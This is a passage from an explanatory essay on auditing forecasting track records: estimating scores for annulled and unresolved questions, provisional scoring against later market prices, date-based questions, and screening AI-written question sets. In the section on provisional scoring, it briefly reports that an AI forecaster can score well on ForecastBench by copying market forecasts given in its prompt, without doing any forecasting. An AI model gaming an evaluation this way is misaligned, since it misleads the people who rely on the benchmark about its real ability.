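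The same method can estimate the average for every question asked. Since the list has 80 long-range questions and 20 usable scores for them, each of those scores gets a weight of 4:

(120 × 0.14 + 80 × 0.24) / 200 = 36 / 200 = 0.180

This calculation has to exclude the six early resolutions. Including them would raise the long-range average from 0.24 to 0.288 and the estimate for the full list to 0.199. Weighting multiplies any bias already in a group, so an auditor should apply the due-question rule before weighting.

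The method assumes that, within each kind, the missing questions would have had the same average score as the scored ones. That is reasonable for questions annulled over flaws spotted early, but not for those annulled after a surprising event. If the 12 annulled questions would have averaged 0.30 rather than 0.14, the average for the due questions would be 0.173, not 0.160. If instead the 10 questions that lost their measure were easy and would have averaged 0.10, the average for the due questions would be 0.151.

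Sorting questions into narrower kinds can make the assumption more believable. The auditor could separate benchmark questions from policy questions. Forecasts on annulled questions are usually still available, so the auditor could also separate questions whose early forecasts were near 50% from those whose early forecasts were near 0 or 100%. The kinds should depend only on facts known before the outcome. But narrower kinds contain fewer scores, so a few questions can end up with very large weights.

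The 0.180 already has this problem, because 20 questions carry 40% of its weight. The 128 scores therefore give about the same precision as 88 equally weighted ones (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). If individual Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.04 for the 0.156 and ±0.05 for the 0.180, both larger than any of the corrections.

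An auditor who weights the Brier score should weight the calibration check too. The usual formulas for separating calibration from other parts of the Brier score do not readily handle unequal weights, but *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) provides versions that do.

ForecastBench, the test of AI forecasters, shows why the mix needs correcting. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from forecasting platforms ("market questions"), and a program generates the other half from regularly updated data such as share prices ("dataset questions"). *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used two rounds from late 2025. By April 2026, about 200 dataset questions but only about 100 market questions had resolved in each round, so market questions would have made up about a third of a simple average.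 The researchers restored the even split by taking 100 of each kind. Weights of 2.5 for market questions and 1.25 for dataset questions would have produced the same split without discarding any scores.

### When a kind of question has no scores

If no question of some kind has a score, calculating that kind's weight would require dividing by zero. An auditor can easily miss this when the categories are broad. Suppose the 30 long-range questions that have come due in the audit ran for three years, and the other 50 run for ten. The estimate of 0.180 then uses three-year questions to represent ten-year ones, and no ten-year question has yet come due to show whether the two kinds are similar.

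The auditor can make that dependence visible. If the 150 due questions would average 0.160 and the other 50 would average x, the average for the full list is

(150 × 0.160 + 50x) / 200 = 0.12 + 0.25x

With x at 0.14, the result is 0.155, and with x at 0.35 it is about 0.21. The six early scores provide only a weak check on the estimate. For all 50 questions to average 0.24, the 44 still open would have to average 0.211. That is plausible, because the questions that resolved yes early were all about events that forecasters had thought fairly unlikely.

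The same problem could affect the 0.160. If all ten questions that lost their measure asked about the size of secret models, and no such question was ever scored, then sorting by horizon would estimate their scores from unrelated long-range questions. The auditor should either leave such questions out of the estimate and say so, or give a range.

ForecastBench also has several empty categories. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) set eight horizons for dataset questions, from seven days to ten years. The first round was in July 2024, so none of the three-, five- or ten-year forecasts had come due by the end of 2026. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) used 25 of the 29 available ForecastBench rounds and left out four recent ones because too few of their market questions had resolved.

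### Scoring open questions against a later forecast

When ForecastBench launched, it scored forecasts on market questions before the questions resolved. The provisional score was the squared difference between the forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast on the source platform. Once a question resolved, an ordinary Brier score replaced it. Karger and colleagues considered the provisional score a good estimate because crowd forecasts tend to move towards the truth as resolution approaches.

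For an audit, however, the squared difference is too low. If the original forecast was 30% and the market price is now 40%, the squared difference is 0.01. But if the price is right, the forecast has a 40% chance of scoring 0.49 (if the question resolves yes) and a 60% chance of scoring 0.09 (if it resolves no). Its expected Brier score is therefore 0.4 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.25.

In general, for an original forecast p and an accurate later price q,

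expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The squared difference is only the first term. The second is the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. It is close to zero when the price is near 0 or 100%, so the approximation works for nearly settled questions. For a question with years to run, the second term can be as large as 0.25.

Leaving out the second term does not affect a ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, because the term is the same for all of them. But an average that mixes squared differences with real Brier scores will look too good. If prices are well calibrated, the missing term equals, on average, the prices' own Brier score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that market prices scored 0.0767 on 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions, so on similar questions the squared difference would be too low by about 0.077 on average.

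That is about as large as the superforecasters' whole score. In 2024, Karger and colleagues reported a market score of 0.074 for them on 76 questions, some of which were still open. By August 2026, 57 market questions from that round had resolved, and Dominus calculated a Brier score of 0.083 on those. The score rose, as expected, though the two sets of questions differ.

Later work can also repeat provisional scores without identifying them as provisional. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reported the superforecasters' score on the same 76 questions as 0.0740 and described it as an ordinary Brier score. Only 57 of the questions had resolved even by the following August, so at least 19 of the scores in that average appear to have been provisional.

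The full formula includes the missing term, but it still depends on the price being calibrated. Prices on distant questions are the most doubtful, because traders have little reason to tie up money for years to correct a small error. Even prices in busy markets can miss available information. Alur and colleagues collected 322 markets that had been open for at least a week with at least 5,000 contracts traded, and tested each at five dates. The prices scored 0.1106, better than the researchers' own AI system, but combining the two did better than the prices alone.

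Provisional scoring also fails if the forecaster copied the crowd. Paleka and colleagues point out that an AI system that looks up the current market forecast can match ForecastBench's standard for open questions without doing any forecasting. This is a risk because some versions of the test include a recent market forecast in the prompt. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it received and were identical to them on 26 of 122 questions.

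This problem is even more basic when the audit is of a platform's own crowd. If the auditor scores the Metaculus community's 2024 forecasts against its 2026 forecasts, any forecast that didn't change gets a squared difference of zero, however wrong it is. For those forecasts, the full formula would give the score the community expected, which is correct only if the community is calibrated, and calibration is one of the things the audit is meant to test.

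A price from another platform is better, but can be hard to find for the same question. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a test whose questions were mostly written by AI agents, used 249 keyword searches to look for matching Polymarket contracts. It found matches for 21 questions, but only two of the contracts were identical to the test's questions. The other 19 had a different source for the outcome or a different rule for postponed events. The auditor also has to check whether traders on the other platform were following the crowd being audited.

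Suppose the auditor of the 200 questions does find suitable prices for the 44 still open. The average squared difference from the original forecasts is 0.02, and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.18, so the expected Brier score is 0.20. The six early resolutions can now be included, because the open questions they were competing with also have scores:

(24 + 6 × 0.45 + 44 × 0.20) / 200 = 35.5 / 200 = 0.178

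This estimate is close to the 0.180 from weighting, although it relies on prices instead of the 20 due long-range questions. The 24 is the weighted total for the 150 due questions, so both estimates depend on the same assumption about annulled and lost questions. If the auditor had used only the squared differences, the result would have been 0.138, better than any of the averages so far.

ForecastBench seems to have stopped using provisional scores for market questions. Using resolved questions alone, Dominus got 75.58 for the superforecasters, close to their published score of 75.6, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfection earns 100. Dropping provisional scores makes copying less rewarding but allows surprisingly-early bias to return. For example, a September 2025 round asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, and if that question resolves early, it will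 almost certainly resolve yes. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, warns that the results may shift as more questions resolve.

The leaderboard limits the effect by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question. An early surprise then worsens a forecaster's result only to the extent that it raises their Brier score more than the market's. Because this adjusts for question difficulty, the institute can also compare forecasters who answered different questions. Bastani and colleagues caution that confidence in the ranking falls when few questions overlap, and GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common.

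Dominus tested whether the mix of questions still mattered after this adjustment. The superforecasters' score was 0.0173 better than the market's on their 57 questions. Reweighting those questions to match the wider pool's mix of certain and uncertain prices barely changed the advantage, to 0.0179. Compared with the pool, the superforecasters had answered proportionally more questions with middling prices and fewer with near-certain prices, but the effects of these two differences nearly cancelled out.

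### Which figure to use

If the auditor doesn't want to make any assumption about the missing questions, the best and worst possible averages for the due set come from giving all 22 missing questions a score of 0 or 1:

19.92 / 150 = 0.133

(19.92 + 22) / 150 = 0.279

| Figure | What it describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.169 | Everything that has resolved | Includes early yeses without the matching noes |
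| 0.156 | Due questions with a score | Omits 22 due questions |
| 0.160 | All 150 due questions | Assumes the missing 22 resemble scored questions with the same range |
| 0.180 | All 200 questions asked | Also assumes the 50 not yet due will score like the 20 long-range ones |
| 0.133 to 0.279 | Limits for all 150 due questions | Too wide to settle most disputes |

The 0.156 is the safest summary of the record so far. The 0.160, together with the limits, is the better guide to how the platform did on every question it was supposed to have answered by now. The 0.180 is the most relevant to deciding how far to trust a typical forecast on the site, including those about the distant future, but it is also the most speculative.

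The corrections move the average in different directions because the missing questions differ from the scored ones in several ways. Removing the early yeses improves it by 0.013, since those six forecasts were below 50% and scored badly. Restoring the lost long-range questions worsens it by 0.004, and counting the long-range questions that are not yet due worsens it by another 0.020. With only the first correction, the published 0.169 appears to understate the forecasters' accuracy, but with all three it appears to overstate it.

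On another platform, these corrections could have the opposite effect, for instance if forecasters had expected the early yes resolutions, or if most long-range questions had asked about very unlikely events.

Neither method can account for questions that nobody wrote, because weighting needs a count of the missing questions and provisional scoring needs an original forecast for each one. Even the 0.180 estimate therefore covers only these 200 questions, not everything important about AI.

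### What a track record should report

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* is a good example of accounting for every question. It reports that AI agents wrote 292 candidate questions, of which 254 were released, 31 were discarded and 7 were left unresolved, so readers can see that 13% of the candidates are missing from the released set.

The counts are not enough without the questions' scheduled dates, though. The same benchmark admits a Polymarket question only if it had resolved by 16 September 2026, 199 days after the main forecast date. A question with a deadline after 16 September could therefore qualify only by resolving early, and an automatic search for an early version of the benchmark selected questions with deadlines up to 671 days away.

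An honest track record needs only a few figures, shown here for the invented audit:

- **Questions asked and due, by horizon:** 120 short-range, all due, and 80 long-range, of which 30 are due.
- **What happened to the due questions:** 128 scored, 12 annulled and 10 lost with their measure.
- **Early resolutions, kept separate:** 6 of the 50 questions not yet due, all yes, averaging 0.45.
- **Scores on due questions:** 0.14 for short-range, 0.24 for long-range and 0.156 overall, with the time at which the forecasts were read and the score from always answering the base rate.
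- **Estimates for the missing questions:** 0.160 for everything due and 0.180 for everything asked, with the assumptions behind each.
- **Worst-case limits for the due questions:** 0.133 to 0.279.

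## Writing a question set that loses fewer questions

The designer of a new set of AI forecasting questions can prevent many questions from going missing, whereas an auditor can only estimate the scores of those that already have. Every precaution has a drawback, and some narrow what the set covers.

### Naming a fallback source

The easiest precaution is to name a second source. Metaculus' *Question Template* includes a 2020 example about US unemployment claims that relies on Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. If those figures become unavailable, a New York Times article can be used to resolve the question, and if that fails too, the question resolves as ambiguous.

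A fallback source only makes sense if the question is about a fact and not about the original source. No other source can replace the World Health Organization in a question about when it will declare a pandemic over. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* tells moderators to check whether the question's author means the fact or the source. By default, Metaculus assumes that the fact matters more.

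A fallback source may measure something different from the original source. Estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's size differ by up to a factor of 12, so a question that switched from a company's own figure to an outside estimate could easily get a different answer. The designer should choose the fallback before anyone knows the result, and check that the two sources have agreed in the past.

The designer also needs a rule for data sources that shut down. Suppose a question asks whether the top score on a benchmark will pass 70% by December, and the maintainers close the leaderboard in March, when the top score is 62%.

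| Rule | Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use the last published value | No | Treats an end to testing as an end to progress |
| Use scores that developers publish themselves | Depends on what they publish | Favours yes, since companies prefer to publish high scores |
| Annul the question | None | Loses the forecast |

Using developers' scores preserves the most information, but the designer should specify in advance which version of the test counts and whether a model may make several attempts.

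### When precise wording misses the point

Detailed rules can make a question easier to resolve but less useful. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* gives the example of a question meant to forecast COVID-19 cases in early 2020, which could end up forecasting how quickly laboratories introduced tests. In the discussion below the post, its author argues that a rule to use the last value from a discontinued source can make a question worse. The author also describes a question about whether one particular gun control bill will pass the Senate, which is clear but would resolve no if Congress passed the same measure as part of another bill.

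The post therefore recommends that question writers state their intent, so that resolvers can use it when the wording is ambiguous. A question that resolves by "the best published estimate" may also stay resolvable for longer than one that relies on a single named source, though someone then has to decide which estimate is best.

A commenter replied that the harm from uncertain resolutions outweighs the benefit of sometimes resolving a question more correctly. They had become less comfortable using Polymarket after it, in their opinion, changed the criteria for a US election market. The author suggested that intent should decide only where the wording is unclear, but the commenter pointed out that people disagree about what is clear, and thought a flexible approach is hard to sustain outside a small group of like-minded people.

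*Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) separates ambiguous questions from misaligned ones, whose wording is clear but doesn't match what the asker wanted to know. In one market, traders bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, with confirmation required from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched a missile, but the department would not confirm it, so the market resolved no. Gil notes that traders seem to have forecast the launch itself, so the price was still useful to readers even though the traders who were right lost money. Their forecasts would count against them in a track record.

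For a public AI question set, the commenter's objection is strong, but a statement of intent still helps if it only settles ambiguities.

Gil also suggests asking several precise questions about one broad subject, so that a single poorly chosen question matters less. But forecasters have limited time, so they may skip some of the questions, or they may lose interest in those that seem far from the subject.

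Another option is to forecast the annulment itself. Augur, a prediction market built on the Ethereum blockchain, lets traders buy a contract that pays out if a question proves invalid. This gives traders a reason to look for flaws early, and other forecasters can treat a high price as a warning. Gil adds that scammers profited from an old version of Augur by creating invalid questions. A site that doesn't use money could pair a question with a second one about the chance that the first will be annulled, though doing this for every question would double the number of questions. An auditor could later use the answers to help weight questions by their chance of being scored.

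### Asking about several dates

A question with a single deadline in 2030 can't enter a fair record until 2030. If forecasters give probabilities for several dates, the earliest ones can be scored much sooner. Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster answers a question about an AI milestone, and the milestone happens in June 2029.

| Will it have happened by the end of… | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
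|---|---|---|---|
| 2027? | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| 2028? | 25% | No | 0.06 |
| 2029? | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| 2030? | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |

At the end of 2027, the designer can score every such question in the set, whether or not its milestone has happened. This avoids surprisingly-early bias, and nobody has to guess how the forecaster spread the 50% over the four years.

Subtracting each forecast from the next also gives the probability for each year, such as 25% − 10% = 15% for 2028. Asking directly for the chance in 2028 *if the milestone has not happened before then* would be a mistake, because the platform would have to annul that question if the milestone happened before 2028.

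ForecastBench uses this design for its dataset questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that 200 of them had produced 591 outcomes at 7, 30 and 90 days, with five later dates still to come.

Adding dates makes more work for forecasters and provides much less new evidence than the number of scores suggests. One surprise in 2029 affects the scores for both 2029 and 2030. Early dates are also usually easier to forecast, because the milestone is unlikely to have happened yet. The designer should therefore report each date separately and treat all scores from one milestone as a group when calculating margins of error.

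### Forecasters who prefer early rewards

Asking about several dates can also make forecasters more honest, provided the platform waits until each date to reward forecasts about it. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that if forecasters are scored as soon as an event happens, those who prefer early rewards gain by overstating the chance that it happens early.

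In their example, Alice leads Bob 1–0 in a best-of-three series. Alice can win the series in the second or third match, but Bob can win it only in the third. A forecaster estimates the probability that Alice wins the series and receives a reward based on the Brier score as soon as the series ends. The forecaster values a reward after the second match 1 + r times as much as the same reward after the third.

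Let p be the forecaster's true probability that Alice wins the series, and a the probability that she wins it in the second match. An early win for Alice now counts for more than the other outcomes, so the forecaster chooses the report G that minimizes

(p + ar)(1 − G)² + (1 − p)G²

The minimum is at

G = (p + ar) / (1 + ar)

If the players are evenly matched, a is 0.5 and p is 0.75. With r at 10%, the best report is 0.80 / 1.05, or about 76%, and with r at 50% it is 80%. If r is zero, or if Alice can't win early, the best report is the true probability. If the question were whether Bob will win, the best report with r at 10% would be about 24% instead of the true 25%.

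Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for date questions scored with the CRPS. Suppose an event is certain to happen within ten years and equally likely at any time. The probability that it happens in the first five years is 50%, but a forecaster who discounts future rewards by 10% a year does best by reporting 62%.

To see whether people behave this way, Hoga and Lehmann took 2,005 binary Metaculus questions and sorted them by hand. They found 775 whose answers came at a fixed time and 798 that could resolve early only as yes. They then compared how well calibrated 202 active forecasters were on the two groups, weighting the forecasts to balance the topics. Their fitted model gives these average forecasts:

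| How often the events happened | Forecast if the time was fixed | Forecast if the event could come early |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 70% | About 70% | 79% |

If the forecasters had been as well calibrated on the events that could come early as on the others, their Brier score on those events would have been over 3.5% better.

The effect could be larger for long-range AI questions. Half the forecasts in the data had horizons under 118 days, and Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow with the horizon. However, only 3% of the forecasts on events that could come early were about AI, so the study is weak evidence about AI forecasts.

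Impatience may not be the cause either. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that a mental bias about events without a fixed date would produce the same pattern. They think this is unlikely because forecasts were too low rather than too high in a small group of questions that could resolve early only as no. But people who expect change sooner than it comes would make both errors. They would overestimate the chance that a government falls by June and underestimate the chance that it survives until then.

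Whatever its cause, impatience makes the forecasts themselves too high, so the error remains after every deadline has passed. Surprisingly-early bias, by contrast, affects only which forecasts an auditor scores. Hoga and Lehmann used only questions that were already due, so early resolutions can't explain their result.

Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies.

| Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
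| Increase later rewards to make up for the wait | The platform has to know how impatient each forecaster is |
| Ask about fixed dates and pay only on those dates | Loses detail about timing between the dates; distant dates may not motivate anyone |
| Offer no rewards | Removes a reason to be accurate, and reputation still matters |
| Correct the forecasts afterwards | Requires knowing exactly how forecasters distort their answers |

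At a discount rate of 10% a year, a reward after ten years would need to be 2.7 times as large as an immediate one. Correcting the forecasts with the Metaculus figures would be risky, because Hoga and Lehmann do not expect the effect to be the same size elsewhere.

They prefer fixed dates for their simplicity. In the AI milestone example, the platform would withhold the end-of-2030 score until that date, even though the milestone happened in June 2029. Forecasters would wait longer for feedback, and someone whose public prediction came true early would still get attention immediately.

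### Scoring rules that favour an early yes

A scoring rule can reward the same exaggeration even if forecasters are perfectly patient. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved this for a rule used by the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. The sites multiplied a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's open period in which the forecaster had an active forecast. If a question resolved early, this period was shorter, so a few days of forecasting could count as full participation.

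Sempere and Lawsen imagine a question with a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks. Otherwise it resolves no after a year. A forecaster says p for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0% from then on. If the answer is yes, those two weeks are the question's whole life, but if it is no, they are only 2/52 of it. The expected score is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

Lower scores are better, and the best choice of p is 74%, which gives an expected score of 0.026. A forecaster who honestly says 10% can expect 0.081, about three times as high.

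The solution is to divide by the question's scheduled life, as Metaculus does. The first two weeks then count as 2/52 whatever happens, and the best forecast is 10%. However, new users are surprised by how few points they earn from early resolutions. The change also does not remove the effect of impatience, since the points for an early yes still arrive first.

Sempere and Lawsen also found a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell who described the temptation. The forecaster was commenting on a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. They wrote that a yes would earn many points, while a no would come only years later, when they would probably no longer care about their score.

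Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the flaw with IARPA during the agency's forecasting tournament, but that other participants voted against changing the rule. Before forecasting starts, a designer should therefore test the scoring rule on questions that can resolve early, because competitors may resist a later change.

### What strict screening leaves out

A designer can also avoid losing questions by rejecting any that look hard to resolve. Bosse and colleagues at the AI company FutureSearch tested this on a large scale in work published in January 2026. They gave AI agents 2,500 texts as inspiration, and the agents drafted 14,073 questions that would resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Other agents rated each draft on quality, clarity and how easily an AI system could resolve it. Only drafts with the top rating on all three were kept. Removing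 duplicates left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts.

A human expert then checked 100 of the 1,499 at random and found that 3 needed annulling. Two of those relied on sources that did not publish the necessary data. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. (The estimate is above 3% because they add one imaginary annulled question and one imaginary sound one to the sample, giving 4/102.)

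This result is encouraging but doesn't show that the machine-written questions were better. The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus rate. The questions also only had to last about three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years. In a separate check, outside forecasters judged 8.1% of 149 questions to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The AI system that resolved the questions annulled only 5 of the 1,499, although a rate of 3.9% implies that nearly 60 needed annulling. In the human-checked sample, it gave a yes or no to two of the three questions that needed annulling. A false outcome is worse than a missing one because nobody looking at the record can tell that it is false. An automated question set therefore needs regular human checks, which took 13 minutes per question on average.

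The 1,499 questions also leaned towards no, with only 29% resolving yes. This was similar to the rate on Metaculus, even though the agents were told to aim for questions with a probability between 30% and 70%. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved no. The AI forecasters also expected too many yeses, giving average probabilities of 37% to 42%. Someone who always answered 29% would have had a Brier score of 0.21, while the best AI forecaster scored 0.134.

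Strict screening is also a form of selection, and it can exclude questions of wide interest. The instructions required a source that was almost certain to exist and an answer that a person could find within about 10 minutes. One example of a question to avoid was whether global AI investment would pass $150 billion, according to a report by a firm such as Gartner or McKinsey. Rejecting this question makes sense because the report might never appear, but many people would like to know the answer.

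The agents were also allowed to change the thresholds in a draft question to make its answer more uncertain. This could turn a question about an important level of AI ability into one about whichever level was hardest to predict.

The screening took place before anyone made a forecast, so it could not have removed questions because they were forecast badly. But the best AI forecaster's 0.134 applies only to questions that are easy to check and due within three months. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used another machine-written set with a similar limit. It cut 1,000 questions to 302, partly by removing those of only local interest, and about 70% of the questions were due within a month.

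A designer can measure the effect of screening by keeping a random sample of the rejected drafts, collecting forecasts on them and paying people to find the answers. Researching 100 rejected questions at half an hour each would take 50 hours. Some would have no clear answer, but the rest would show whether forecasters do worse on questions that are harder to check.

### Fixing the topics and publishing the list

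Bosse and colleagues took 2,000 of their 2,500 starting texts from news articles, most of which covered events from the previous two weeks. They acknowledge that this favours current affairs over science and technology. When they sorted the final questions into 12 topics, the largest was regulation and policy, with 22.5% of the questions, and AI was not one of the topics.

The other 500 texts came from a fixed list, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index, so a company did not have to be in the news to be included. An AI question set could also use a fixed list of subjects, such as benchmark results, company revenue, AI-assisted crime and new laws, with the same number of questions on each. It could also start from the events that McCaslin and colleagues collected from AI experts and superforecasters.

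Each subject on the list also needs to have a question left after screening. If every draft question about AI-assisted crime fails because nobody publishes good figures, the final set will not cover that subject. The designer should either accept a question that takes longer to resolve or publish the subject with a note that no question passed.

Some subjects on a fixed list also produce dull questions that few people answer, and the list becomes outdated. A list from 2021 might not have mentioned chatbots. One solution is to reserve a fifth of the questions for new subjects and report the scores on those questions separately.

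Finally, the designer can publish every question at the start, with its wording, sources and scheduled resolution date. Anyone can then count the questions that later disappear, and the organisers can't quietly drop one that embarrasses them. They also can't correct bad wording unnoticed, but they can publish a dated correction alongside the old version.

People who see a published question also learn which outcomes are worth influencing. Gil quotes an account of a Polymarket question about how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, counting deletions. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a livestream and offered more if he deleted tweets, and several traders made over $10,000. AI companies decide when to release their models and which results to publish, so questions that they can easily settle should not carry large prizes.

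If some questions have to stay secret until they open, the designer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file containing the full list of questions. After releasing the last question, the designer publishes the file, and anyone can recalculate the code to check that nobody has added, removed or reworded a question.
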